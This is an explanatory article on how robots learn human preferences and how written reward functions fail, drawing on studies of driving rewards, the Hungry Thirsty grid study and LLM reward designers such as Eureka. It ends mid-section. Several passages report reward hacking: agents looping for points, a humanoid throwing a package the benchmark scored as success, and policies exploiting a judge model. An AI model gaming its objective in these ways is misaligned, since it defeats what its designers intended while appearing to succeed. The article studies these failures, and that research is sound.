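# How Robots Learn What People Want: The Limits of Written Cost Functions and the Use of Questions

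## Why a robot's objective has to come from people

Reward learning is a field of robotics and artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can find out what people want from it. Many robots choose their movements by optimization. An engineer writes a cost function, which is a formula that scores behaviour, and software searches for the behaviour with the lowest score. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Robots have become good at the search. Writing the formula is harder because it depends on what some person wants, not on a law of physics, and people find it difficult to put what they want into numbers. Reward learning therefore leaves part of the formula unspecified, and people fill it in through what they demonstrate, correct, choose or write down.

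### From a formula to a movement

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. At each moment the arm has a state (the positions and velocities of its joints) and takes an action (the torques its motors apply). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task.

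A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a person may care about. For a similar coffee task in simulation, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used four: the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. Their software measures the features at every step of a trajectory and adds them up, which gives a short list of numbers, φ(trajectory). The weights, w, say how much each feature counts. The reward is the weighted sum:

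R(trajectory) = w·φ(trajectory)

Suppose only two features matter: the delivery time in seconds and the number of those seconds the mug spends above the laptop. Trajectory A goes around the laptop, and trajectory B goes over it. A careful owner gives these features weights of −1 and −3, while an owner whose laptop is old and broken gives them weights of −1 and 0.

| Trajectory | Duration | Time above laptop | Reward, careful owner | Reward, indifferent owner |
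|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, around the laptop | 8 s | 0 s | −8 | −8 |
| B, over the laptop | 7 s | 1 s | −10 | −7 |

The same arm in the same kitchen should take A for the first owner and B for the second. Only the weights differ.

A planner uses the weights to search for the trajectory with the highest R. A real arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so the software typically starts with one and adjusts it until R stops improving. A controller then moves the joints along the result. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead learns by practice. It tries actions, often in a simulator, collects reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to increase the expected total reward. Some of the newest robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and instructions into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced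 one such model. Training these networks also means raising or lowering a score that somebody has to choose.

The weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, since a feature can be any function of the state. Its weakness is that anything missing from the list of features effectively has a weight of zero, so the planner will sacrifice it for the smallest gain in a listed feature.

### Whose objective it is

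The intended objective is what the person wants, which the robot cannot observe. The proxy objective is the cost or reward function that somebody wrote down to stand for it. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as a case where the two can easily differ, because a driver balances several goals at once and it may be hard to write down exactly how they trade off. A classic example of the problem is a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning, and so repeatedly dumps out the same dirt and cleans it up again.

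Losey and colleagues created such gaps on purpose. The arm's formula left out the tilt of the cup in one task, the cup's height above the table in another, and the laptop underneath in a third. As a result, the arm tipped the cup, carried it too high, or passed over the laptop. The arm was working correctly in each case, because the trajectory was good according to the formula it had.

A more careful engineer might have caught all three omissions, but the designer who builds or programs a robot is seldom the end user it serves. Anca Dragan, a roboticist then at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point in a 2018 keynote for which the abstract appears on the website of CIPPRS, a Canadian society for image processing and pattern recognition. She wrote in the abstract that designers misspecify what they mean, and that the robot then ships to someone else, whose intention is the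 one that should count. Losey and colleagues add that end users differ from one another and that one user's objective can change from day to day. Better engineering can help designers specify what they mean, but it can't tell them what a particular user wants, such as how high above the table to hold a mug.

### Reading a choice as evidence

If the weights are unknown, the robot can hold a belief, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and revise it whenever a person does something informative. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

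P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

In words, the new probability of a set of weights is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. The rule needs a model of how people answer. Suppose the robot poses a comparison query: it shows two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. The usual assumption is the noisy-choice model:

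P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

When the two rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person picks A. A reward gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to about 73%, a gap of 2 to about 88%, and a gap of 5 to more than 99%. People mostly pick the better option, and they make more mistakes when the options are close.

Suppose the arm starts out treating a new user as equally likely to have the weights of either owner in the table. It shows the user A and B, and the user picks A, the detour. The careful owner would pick A 88% of the time (the reward gap is 2) and the indifferent owner 27% of the time (the gap is −1). By Bayes' rule, the probability of the careful weights rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If the user picks the detour again in a second query with the same reward gaps, and errors in the two answers are independent, the probability rises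 to about 91%. A model that assumed flawless choices would have given the careful weights a probability of 100% after the first answer, so a single slip of the user's finger would have permanently ruled out the true weights.

The model has a setting for how much noise to assume in the person's choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, multiply the rewards by a coefficient, β. At β = 0, the person chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. As β grows, the person approaches a perfect chooser, and in the limit each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. Scaling up all the weights has the same effect as raising β. If both of the careful owner's weights were ten times larger, the planner would still pick A, but the model would predict that the owner almost never errs. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using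 the exponential form. If a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available reward, the noisy-choice model is the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond that fact. Real people depart from this model, and setting β too high is particularly harmful, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022).

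The same model covers much more than answers to questions. Jeon and colleagues treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, many of which nobody lists. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses one trajectory out of all possible trajectories. Someone who hits the off switch chooses to stop the robot where it is rather than let it carry on. Even writing a proxy objective is a choice among the formulas the designer could have written. To learn from any of these choices, the robot needs to know the options and which trajectory each one corresponds to. If it gets the options wrong, it draws the wrong conclusion.

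Losey and colleagues tried this with physical pushes. When a person shoves the arm, their software bends the whole planned path smoothly to fit the shove, treats the result as the path the person would have liked, and compares its features with those of the original plan:

new w = old w + α × (φ(pushed trajectory) − φ(planned trajectory))

Here α sets the size of the step. If the pushed path runs closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up, and the arm replans the rest of the delivery. For speed, the arm keeps only its best estimate of w rather than the full belief. Ten people from the Berkeley community tested two versions of a seven-jointed arm. One version learned from pushes, and the other yielded to a push and then returned to its old path. Participants spent less effort and less time interacting with the learning arm in all three tasks. However, the researchers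 had chosen the correct objective and shown it to the participants beforehand. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can communicate a known objective by pushing, but it didn't measure how well the method recovers preferences that only the user knows.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game

Researchers were working backwards from behaviour to reward before these experiments. Planning produces actions from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by finding a reward function that the observed actions would optimize. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for the standard model of sequential decisions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. They immediately found a difficulty that persists today, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a careful owner would demonstrate a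 path around the laptop, but that path is also optimal under a reward function that gives every trajectory zero. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a heuristic that preferred rewards that separate the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng then worked with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Later in the 2000s, other researchers brought the noisy-choice model into the field by replacing the perfect demonstrator with a noisy one.

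*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward function, and maximize it. The first is that the robot would adopt a person's desires as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning may correctly infer that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee for itself. Its fixed aim should be to increase the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, deeper flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, and making coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains, and points out where the spare beans are, while a good pupil asks questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

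The simplest assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in a shared world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which could be, for instance, the weights on different terms of the reward. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior distribution over θ and observes what the human does. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither teaching nor learning is written into the objective.

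A toy example from the paper quantifies the difference. A person needs paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02 of immediate reward, and the robot infers that the person values the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while an expert who ignores the robot does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

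Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a human steers a robot around a grid and the robot must then act alone. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot estimated the reward clearly better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. However, the simulated teacher tailored its demonstrations to the robot's learning algorithm, which few real users know.

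In assistance games, how the robot's belief should change depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it has just seen, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) singles out as a distinctive feature of these games. A robot that sees one paperclip and one staple should conclude that θ is exactly 0.5 if the person is a pure expert, but only that θ is somewhere near the middle if the person is a teacher. Solving the games also takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational, which made it possible to solve larger problems. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. The basic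 game has one person with a fixed θ, and he noted that reality has many people and changing rewards.

### Specifying the objective as joint work

Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 paper, told Conn (2017), in *Anca Dragan Interview*, that the standard definition of a rational agent wrongly assumes that someone knows exactly which utility function to specify. She said an agent should instead stay uncertain about its objective and work with people to understand and verify it. Her 2018 keynote covered algorithms that let robots work with both designers and end users to estimate the true objective. In an abstract in *Invited talks* (2019), from the AI and ethics conference AIES, she separated two problems: how to optimize when a robot must coordinate with people, and what to optimize in the first place. She proposed treating the second as a collaboration too, with the robotics engineer as one possible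 collaborator. In such a collaboration, the robot can learn about the objective from pushes, comparison queries and the proxy objective, and it can also act to gain information.

Language models can now supply some of what robots once seemed to need to learn from people. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) recalls an early worry about a robot that is told to clean up a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. A decade ago, Dragan saw no way for the robot to know that the cards should stay. Today a language model, if asked, will answer that the person probably cares about them. Dragan, by then at Google DeepMind, thought that asking the model was a promising direction, but she had seen models reverse their answers when the wording of a question changed, and knowledge somewhere inside a model does not automatically become the target it optimizes. Even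 with better models, general knowledge about coffee and laptops won't reveal how close to their elbow a particular person will tolerate a hot mug, unless that person has somehow shown it.

In that talk she also argued for keeping a full distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess, so that a system can represent what the feedback leaves uncertain. This helps when people have said too little, but she conceded that the system will still infer the wrong thing when their feedback is systematically wrong. In July 2025, Dragan applied the same question to robot arms, self-driving cars and Google's Gemini models in *What to optimize for*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. She described what to optimize as a deeper and harder problem than how to optimize it.

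## How cost functions written by people or language models go wrong

Nearly everyone agrees on certain comparisons in driving, such as that leaving a car parked is better than crashing it, so these comparisons offer a simple way to test a written objective. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used such comparisons to examine the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find at the top robotics and machine-learning venues, along with several from venues that focus on driving. They reconstructed the reward function in detail for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten fully described the learning problem.

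### Hints that compete with the goal

People care about the outcomes of a drive, such as whether the car arrives, how long it takes and whether it hits anything. Habits such as keeping to the middle of the lane tend to go with good outcomes. At least 13 of the 19 papers used functions that rewarded habits as well as outcomes. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight, and one penalized changing lanes. Researchers call this reward shaping. It is tempting because a car rewarded only on arrival may practise for a long time before it first arrives, and until then it gets no feedback on which actions were good.

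An optimizer treats a hint about how to reach the goal as part of the goal. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. One of the reviewed papers, on training cars in a racing game, reported that the cars took imperfect lines partly because the reward held them to the centre of the track. Knox and colleagues repeat the advice of two standard textbooks to reward the desired result and leave the method to the learner.

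Hints can also create loopholes. Suppose a robot earns one point for each metre it moves towards a goal and loses nothing for moving away. It can then walk in circles, collecting points on part of every lap, and never reach the goal. Researchers use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for behaviour that scores well on the written reward while defeating its purpose. Knox and colleagues consider both terms unfair to the agent, because it has correctly optimized a flawed function. The problem also occurs outside robotics. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) mentions image models that earn reward when a box they draw overlaps an object and can raise their score by enlarging the box.

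There is a safe way to give hints. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, set out the standard formula, known as potential-based shaping:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here the potential Φ gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal in metres. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a step of one metre towards the goal adds a point and a step of one metre away removes it, so a path that returns to its starting point earns nothing overall from the hints. Over a long trajectory, the potentials of all the later states cancel, leaving only that of the starting state, which the robot can't change. The hints therefore speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

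Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers, including eight of the 13 that clearly used shaping. None of those eight separated its hints from its true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

### The indifference-point test

Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. It is easy to write such a function by accident. For example, if a function gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 3 for a collision, a car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip scores 5 − 3 = 2 points, while a parked car scores 0.

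The other two functions put the trips in the right order, but that is a low bar. All driving carries some risk of a crash, so a reward function also implies an answer to how much risk is acceptable. The indifference-point test works out what that answer is. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and let p be the probability of success at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

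Suppose a successful trip scores +100, a crash −100 and staying parked 0. If p is the probability of success, driving has an expected score of 100p − 100(1 − p), which equals 0 when p = 0.5. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked even for a car that crashes on slightly fewer than half of its trips.

The indifference point is easier to judge as a distance per crash than as a probability. At that point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, which here equals one. The trip that ends in the crash adds half a trip's distance. If trips are 10 km long, the car covers (1 + 0.5) × 10 = 15 km per crash.

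A crash penalty of −100 looks severe beside a reward of +100, which is probably why designers don't notice how lenient it is. To require 100,000 km between crashes with the other two scores unchanged, a designer would have to set the crash score to about −1,000,000.

All nine published functions would have accepted a car that crashed more often than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. The result doesn't depend much on the multiplier, because even the strictest function would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

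A reasonable objection to the test is that a car just starting to learn crashes constantly, so if the penalty for crashing is very large, the car may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. In both cases, the final function reflects the real tolerance for risk. The survey covers research papers up to about 2021, so its counts don't show how companies program the cars they sell.

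Some errors are harder to catch with a single comparison. A driving cost function that rewards progress but leaves out the passengers permits violent braking and acceleration. One that penalizes both collisions and repair bills counts the same dent twice. Driving also affects pedestrians and cyclists, and a function that leaves them out includes no penalty for harming them.

### Trial and error in a small grid

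Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a car with it, watched the result, and adjusted the weights or features until the car drove acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found the same method in use outside driving. Of the 24 reinforcement learning experts it surveyed, 22 (92%) had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

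Booth and colleagues studied what the habit does to rewards using a very small world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. It is hungry on every step except the one right after it eats. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward function for this world assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

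The researchers first ran the experiment without people. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions using Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm could have just as large an effect. With one reward function, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over all of training, while agents trained with A2C averaged 107. Further runs confirmed that the difference was not due to chance. A reward function that works well in one set-up may therefore be nearly useless in another, so a designer who tests only one set-up cannot tell whether the function will work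 in others.

Thirty people then spent an hour each designing a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same world. All of them had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each person earned $40, and those who designed the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus.

Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy directly for each submitted reward, so that poor learning couldn't explain a failure. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. Only 14 did in the hardest layout, where food and water were in opposite corners, so 16 people (53%) had written a reward whose best policy failed at the task. The researchers see this as support for treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, not as a complete statement of it.

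Some participants also appeared to overfit their rewards, tailoring them so closely to one learning set-up that the rewards did badly in others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant P20, for instance, discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The comparison used the researchers' versions of the algorithms, not the participants'. The submitted rewards transferred badly to these versions, though some may have suited the set-up they were tuned for.

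### Why one agent would drink forever

Participant P25 explained the reasoning behind a reward out loud. P25 gave the maximum to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, and −1 to being both, as the worst. P25 placed the two mixed states in between and judged that relieving thirst was better than relieving hunger.

| State | P25's reward | Real task score |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
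| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 |

The agent maximizes its total reward over many steps. Under P25's reward function, it does this by standing at the water and drinking indefinitely, even though the function seems sensible as a list of how pleasant each state is.

A rough calculation shows that the agent can earn more by staying at the water than by going for food. In the hardest 4 × 4 layout, the food is nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. The walk earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. It can then eat for about ten steps before getting thirsty, which earns 10. The walk back, hungry and thirsty, loses 9. The whole trip earns about 3.7 over 28 steps. If the agent instead stays at the water for 28 steps, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, or about 4.8 if it is thirsty on one step in ten. On most trips, the agent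 would also get thirsty before reaching the food, since the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

The error is the small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. P25 meant it as partial credit, but the agent can collect it on every step without ever eating. The plain task score doesn't have this problem because drinking without eating earns nothing.

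Like P25, 83% of the 30 participants said something that amounted to ranking states one at a time, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. P23 noted that an agent would stay at the water collecting reward instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own reward gave 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Almost all participants (97%) added hints, although all the available algorithms could have learned from the plain task score.

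These results come from one toy domain and one-hour sessions, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, and people who spend months on a real robot might catch more of their mistakes. But the participants had only four numbers to choose and a precise definition of success. Designers of driving rewards have to set many more numbers, and nobody can give them the correct metric.

### Attributes that nobody mentions

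P25 included every state in the reward but gave one of them the wrong number. A designer can also leave out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens when a robot optimizes such an incomplete objective for as long as it can.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the person is better off when any of them increases. Raising the attributes uses limited resources, so the robot can't raise them all without limit. The person gives the robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). The person's utility is A + B + C + D, and the resource limit is A² + B² + C²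 + D² ≤ 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose A and B each start at 1, C and D each start at 7, and no attribute can go below zero. The person's utility is then 16. As the system moves resources into A and B, utility rises at first and reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy has no term for C or D, so the system keeps moving resources until A and B are each about 7.1 and C and D are 0. Utility is now about 14.1, lower than at the start, while the proxy has risen steadily from 2 to about 14.1.

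The paper's main theorem shows that, under several conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

- Every attribute must matter to the person and draw on the shared resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns.
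- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.
- The robot must optimize the proxy as far as possible, and nobody may revise the proxy or switch the robot off.

In the example above, the floor at zero keeps the loss small. The harm from a term missing from a robot arm's cost function is often limited too, since the arm can destroy a particular laptop only once. The theorem also doesn't specify how soon the decline begins, so it doesn't show that every incomplete cost function is harmful in practice. But it does give reason to doubt that a better optimizer will make up for a missing term. In the example, a weaker optimizer that stopped halfway would have left the person better off.

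Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. First, the robot could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the robot would have to know what those attributes are. Second, the person could keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. They prove that this yields steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The proofs assume that the person knows which attributes matter most at each moment, which is a demanding assumption for the people in Booth's study.

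### Language models as reward designers

Since designing a reward involves writing code, testing it and revising it, a language model can do the work. The best-known early system was Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built around OpenAI's GPT-4. It runs in a loop:

1. The program gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, with any existing reward function removed.
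2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python. Some of them may not run, but in every environment tested at least one of the first 16 did.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each working candidate, and a separate fitness function, such as a yes-or-no test of success, scores the policy.
4. The program selects the best candidate and writes a summary of its training, which lists how each term of the reward and the fitness score changed over time.
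5. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 new versions of the winner. It may change a weight, rewrite a term or add a new one.

Each run has five rounds. With five runs per task, Eureka tried 400 reward functions for each task, while Booth's participants tried about four each. On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts in 83% of cases, with an average improvement of 52%. When GPT-4 saw only the fitness score instead of the full summaries in step 4, performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Ma and colleagues also found that Eureka could improve on rewards written by people, even poor ones. They suggest that people usually know which variables belong in a reward but are worse at combining them, which fits what happened in Hungry Thirsty.

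Eureka still works by trial and error, but faster and on a larger scale. Ma and colleagues trained all the final policies with one algorithm at fixed settings, so they didn't test whether the rewards were overfitted in Booth's sense. More importantly, the people who designed the tasks also supplied the fitness function in step 3. Eureka searches for a reward that leads to a high fitness score, and if the fitness function omits something, nothing in the loop will correct the omission.

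Ma and colleagues recognized this and tried a version in which a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change. Twenty people compared videos of humanoids trained with and without these comments. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, which ran a little more slowly but looked safer and more stable. The original fitness function could not measure how safe or stable the gait looked.

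### Success by the wrong route

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between completing a task and doing it as instructed. In one test, a simulated humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target, and the benchmark counted this as a success. Eureka's training summaries contain only numbers, which can be similar for a thrown package and a pushed one.

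The Reward Design Agent adds a model that analyzes videos. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the box, and writes reward functions with a term for each subtask. After training, it analyzes videos of each policy, scores every subtask as failed, partly done or done, and gives a reason for each score. It then uses these reasons to revise the list of subtasks and the code.

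In one round, the humanoid moved the box by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 wrote that contact with the hands was weak and that the reward for forward motion outweighed it. It then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the contact of whichever hand is pressing less, so pushing the box forward earns no reward if either hand leaves it.

Lee and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own test. They measured alignment, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, by having GPT-4.1 rate videos on a five-point scale and converting the ratings to a range from 0 to 1.

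| Who wrote the reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Numerical feedback was nearly enough on short tabletop tasks, where there are few ways to succeed. On the longer humanoid tasks, the systems differed in alignment but not in success. This was clearest on the package task, where the Reward Design Agent reached full success early in its search with an alignment score of only 0.30, and further revisions raised alignment to 0.68. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have stopped at the early version, in which the humanoid leaned.

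These alignment scores should be treated with some caution because a language model produced them. The system revised its rewards to satisfy one OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model gave the final scores, so the two may share blind spots. Models that score robot videos can also make obvious mistakes. In a test described in *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to open a drawer, and 2 out of 5 when the robot succeeded. Using a video model as the judge replaces one proxy objective with a broader one, and a policy trained hard enough against it might learn to exploit the model's errors.

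In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka with a newer language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on tasks that specify a style of movement. Even with this stronger model, a simulated four-legged robot scored 79.6% on a measure of gait computed from the simulator when told to trot, but 0.8% when told to canter. Their own system, which also learns from videos and keeps a record of earlier attempts, scored 86.8% and 70.5% on the same two tasks.

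The measures sometimes gave conflicting results, however. For a simulated four-legged "ant" that was supposed to crawl sideways like a crab, the video model gave ROOT's result 4.44 out of 5 and that of an older method, Text2Reward, 2.72. But the measure based on foot contacts put Text2Reward ahead, by 65% to 48%. When people compared pairs of videos, they preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51–63% of cases, a much smaller advantage than in some of the automatic scores.

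Language models therefore now do much of the work that Booth's participants got wrong, and they do it better than the human experts in these benchmarks. But they still work from an instruction and a test of success that someone else supplies. If the instruction had been only to get the package to the target, throwing the package would have satisfied it.

### Checking a reward before relying on it

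The crash test of Knox and colleagues requires no training. A designer only has to compare how a person and a reward function rank a few trips. Muslimani and colleagues turned this idea into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same set by expected total reward. When there are no ties, the coefficient is:

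(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The coefficient runs from −1, when the two rankings are reversed, to 1, when they match. The full formula adds a correction for ties. Calculating the coefficient doesn't require knowing the true reward function. Potential-based hints don't change it as long as the trajectories in each compared pair start from the same situation.

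In their worked example, also about driving, a reward function gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth option is a risky drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected reward is 9 − 5 = 4. The function therefore ranks the risky drive above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

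Lowering the crash score to −100 makes the risky drive worth 9 − 10 = −1, which corrects the ranking and raises the coefficient to a perfect 1. But the new function still scores driving above parking for a car that crashes on one trip in twelve. The coefficient detects only disagreements about the trajectories in the set, and it gives a fatal error the same weight as a trivial one. It works best alongside the indifference-point test, which finds the exact level of risk at which a function scores taking the risk and avoiding it equally.

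Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly tried to pick the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. When participants saw only the functions and a ranking of 12 trajectories, they chose the function that produced better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficients, they did so 93% of the time and reported a lower mental workload. The ranking supposedly came from a domain expert, but the researchers had generated it from the task's real score, so it had none of the mistakes or inconsistencies of a human ranking. They also didn't count the time a person would need to produce one. The study shows that the coefficient helps people use a good ranking, but it didn't test how well the coefficient works with an ordinary one.

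Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to prevent errors while the designer is still deciding what to include. The designer lists everything they want and asks why each item matters, continuing until the list contains only things that matter in themselves. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. Applying this step to the driving papers would have called the lane-centre bonus into question, since nobody values the centre of the lane for its own sake.

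The designer next finds measurable quantities for these objectives, such as trip duration in seconds or cost in dollars, and draws a graph of which quantities cause which others. An algorithm then picks the cheapest set that covers everything on the list. A quantity is covered if it is in the set or if all of its direct causes are covered. This helps avoid counting the same thing twice, but replacing an outcome with its causes is safe only if the graph includes all of them. If one is missing, the designer may reward a habit again.

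In the last step, a person compares pairs of made-up trajectories, and the algorithm uses the answers to set the weights. It chooses each pair so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Shi and Knox report no experiments, and they assume the person always answers correctly, which is equivalent to an infinite β in the noisy-choice model.

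## Why the problem is harder when people react to the robot

The checks described so far score finished trajectories. When people are nearby, a robot can't determine its trajectory alone, because the cost of a move depends on how they react to it. The planner therefore needs a response model, which predicts how a person will react to each action the robot might take. It also needs a cost function that still gives good results once the robot can exploit those reactions.

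### Three ways to model another driver

Suppose an autonomous car is merging into a lane where a human driver is coming up from behind. It can cut in close, at a cost of 1 to the car and an extra 5 to the driver, who has to brake. Or it can take longer and merge with a wide gap, at a cost of 3 to the car and nothing extra to the driver. A collision would cost each of them 1,000.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways to plan a robot car's motion near a human driver. Most planners predict what the driver will do and then plan around the prediction. The prediction may assume a constant speed or come from a policy learned from data, but it doesn't change with the robot's plan, so the driver is effectively a moving obstacle. Other planners assume that the driver and the robot cooperate to minimize a joint cost. Game-theoretic planners give the driver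 a separate cost function and predict how the driver would respond to each plan the robot could choose.

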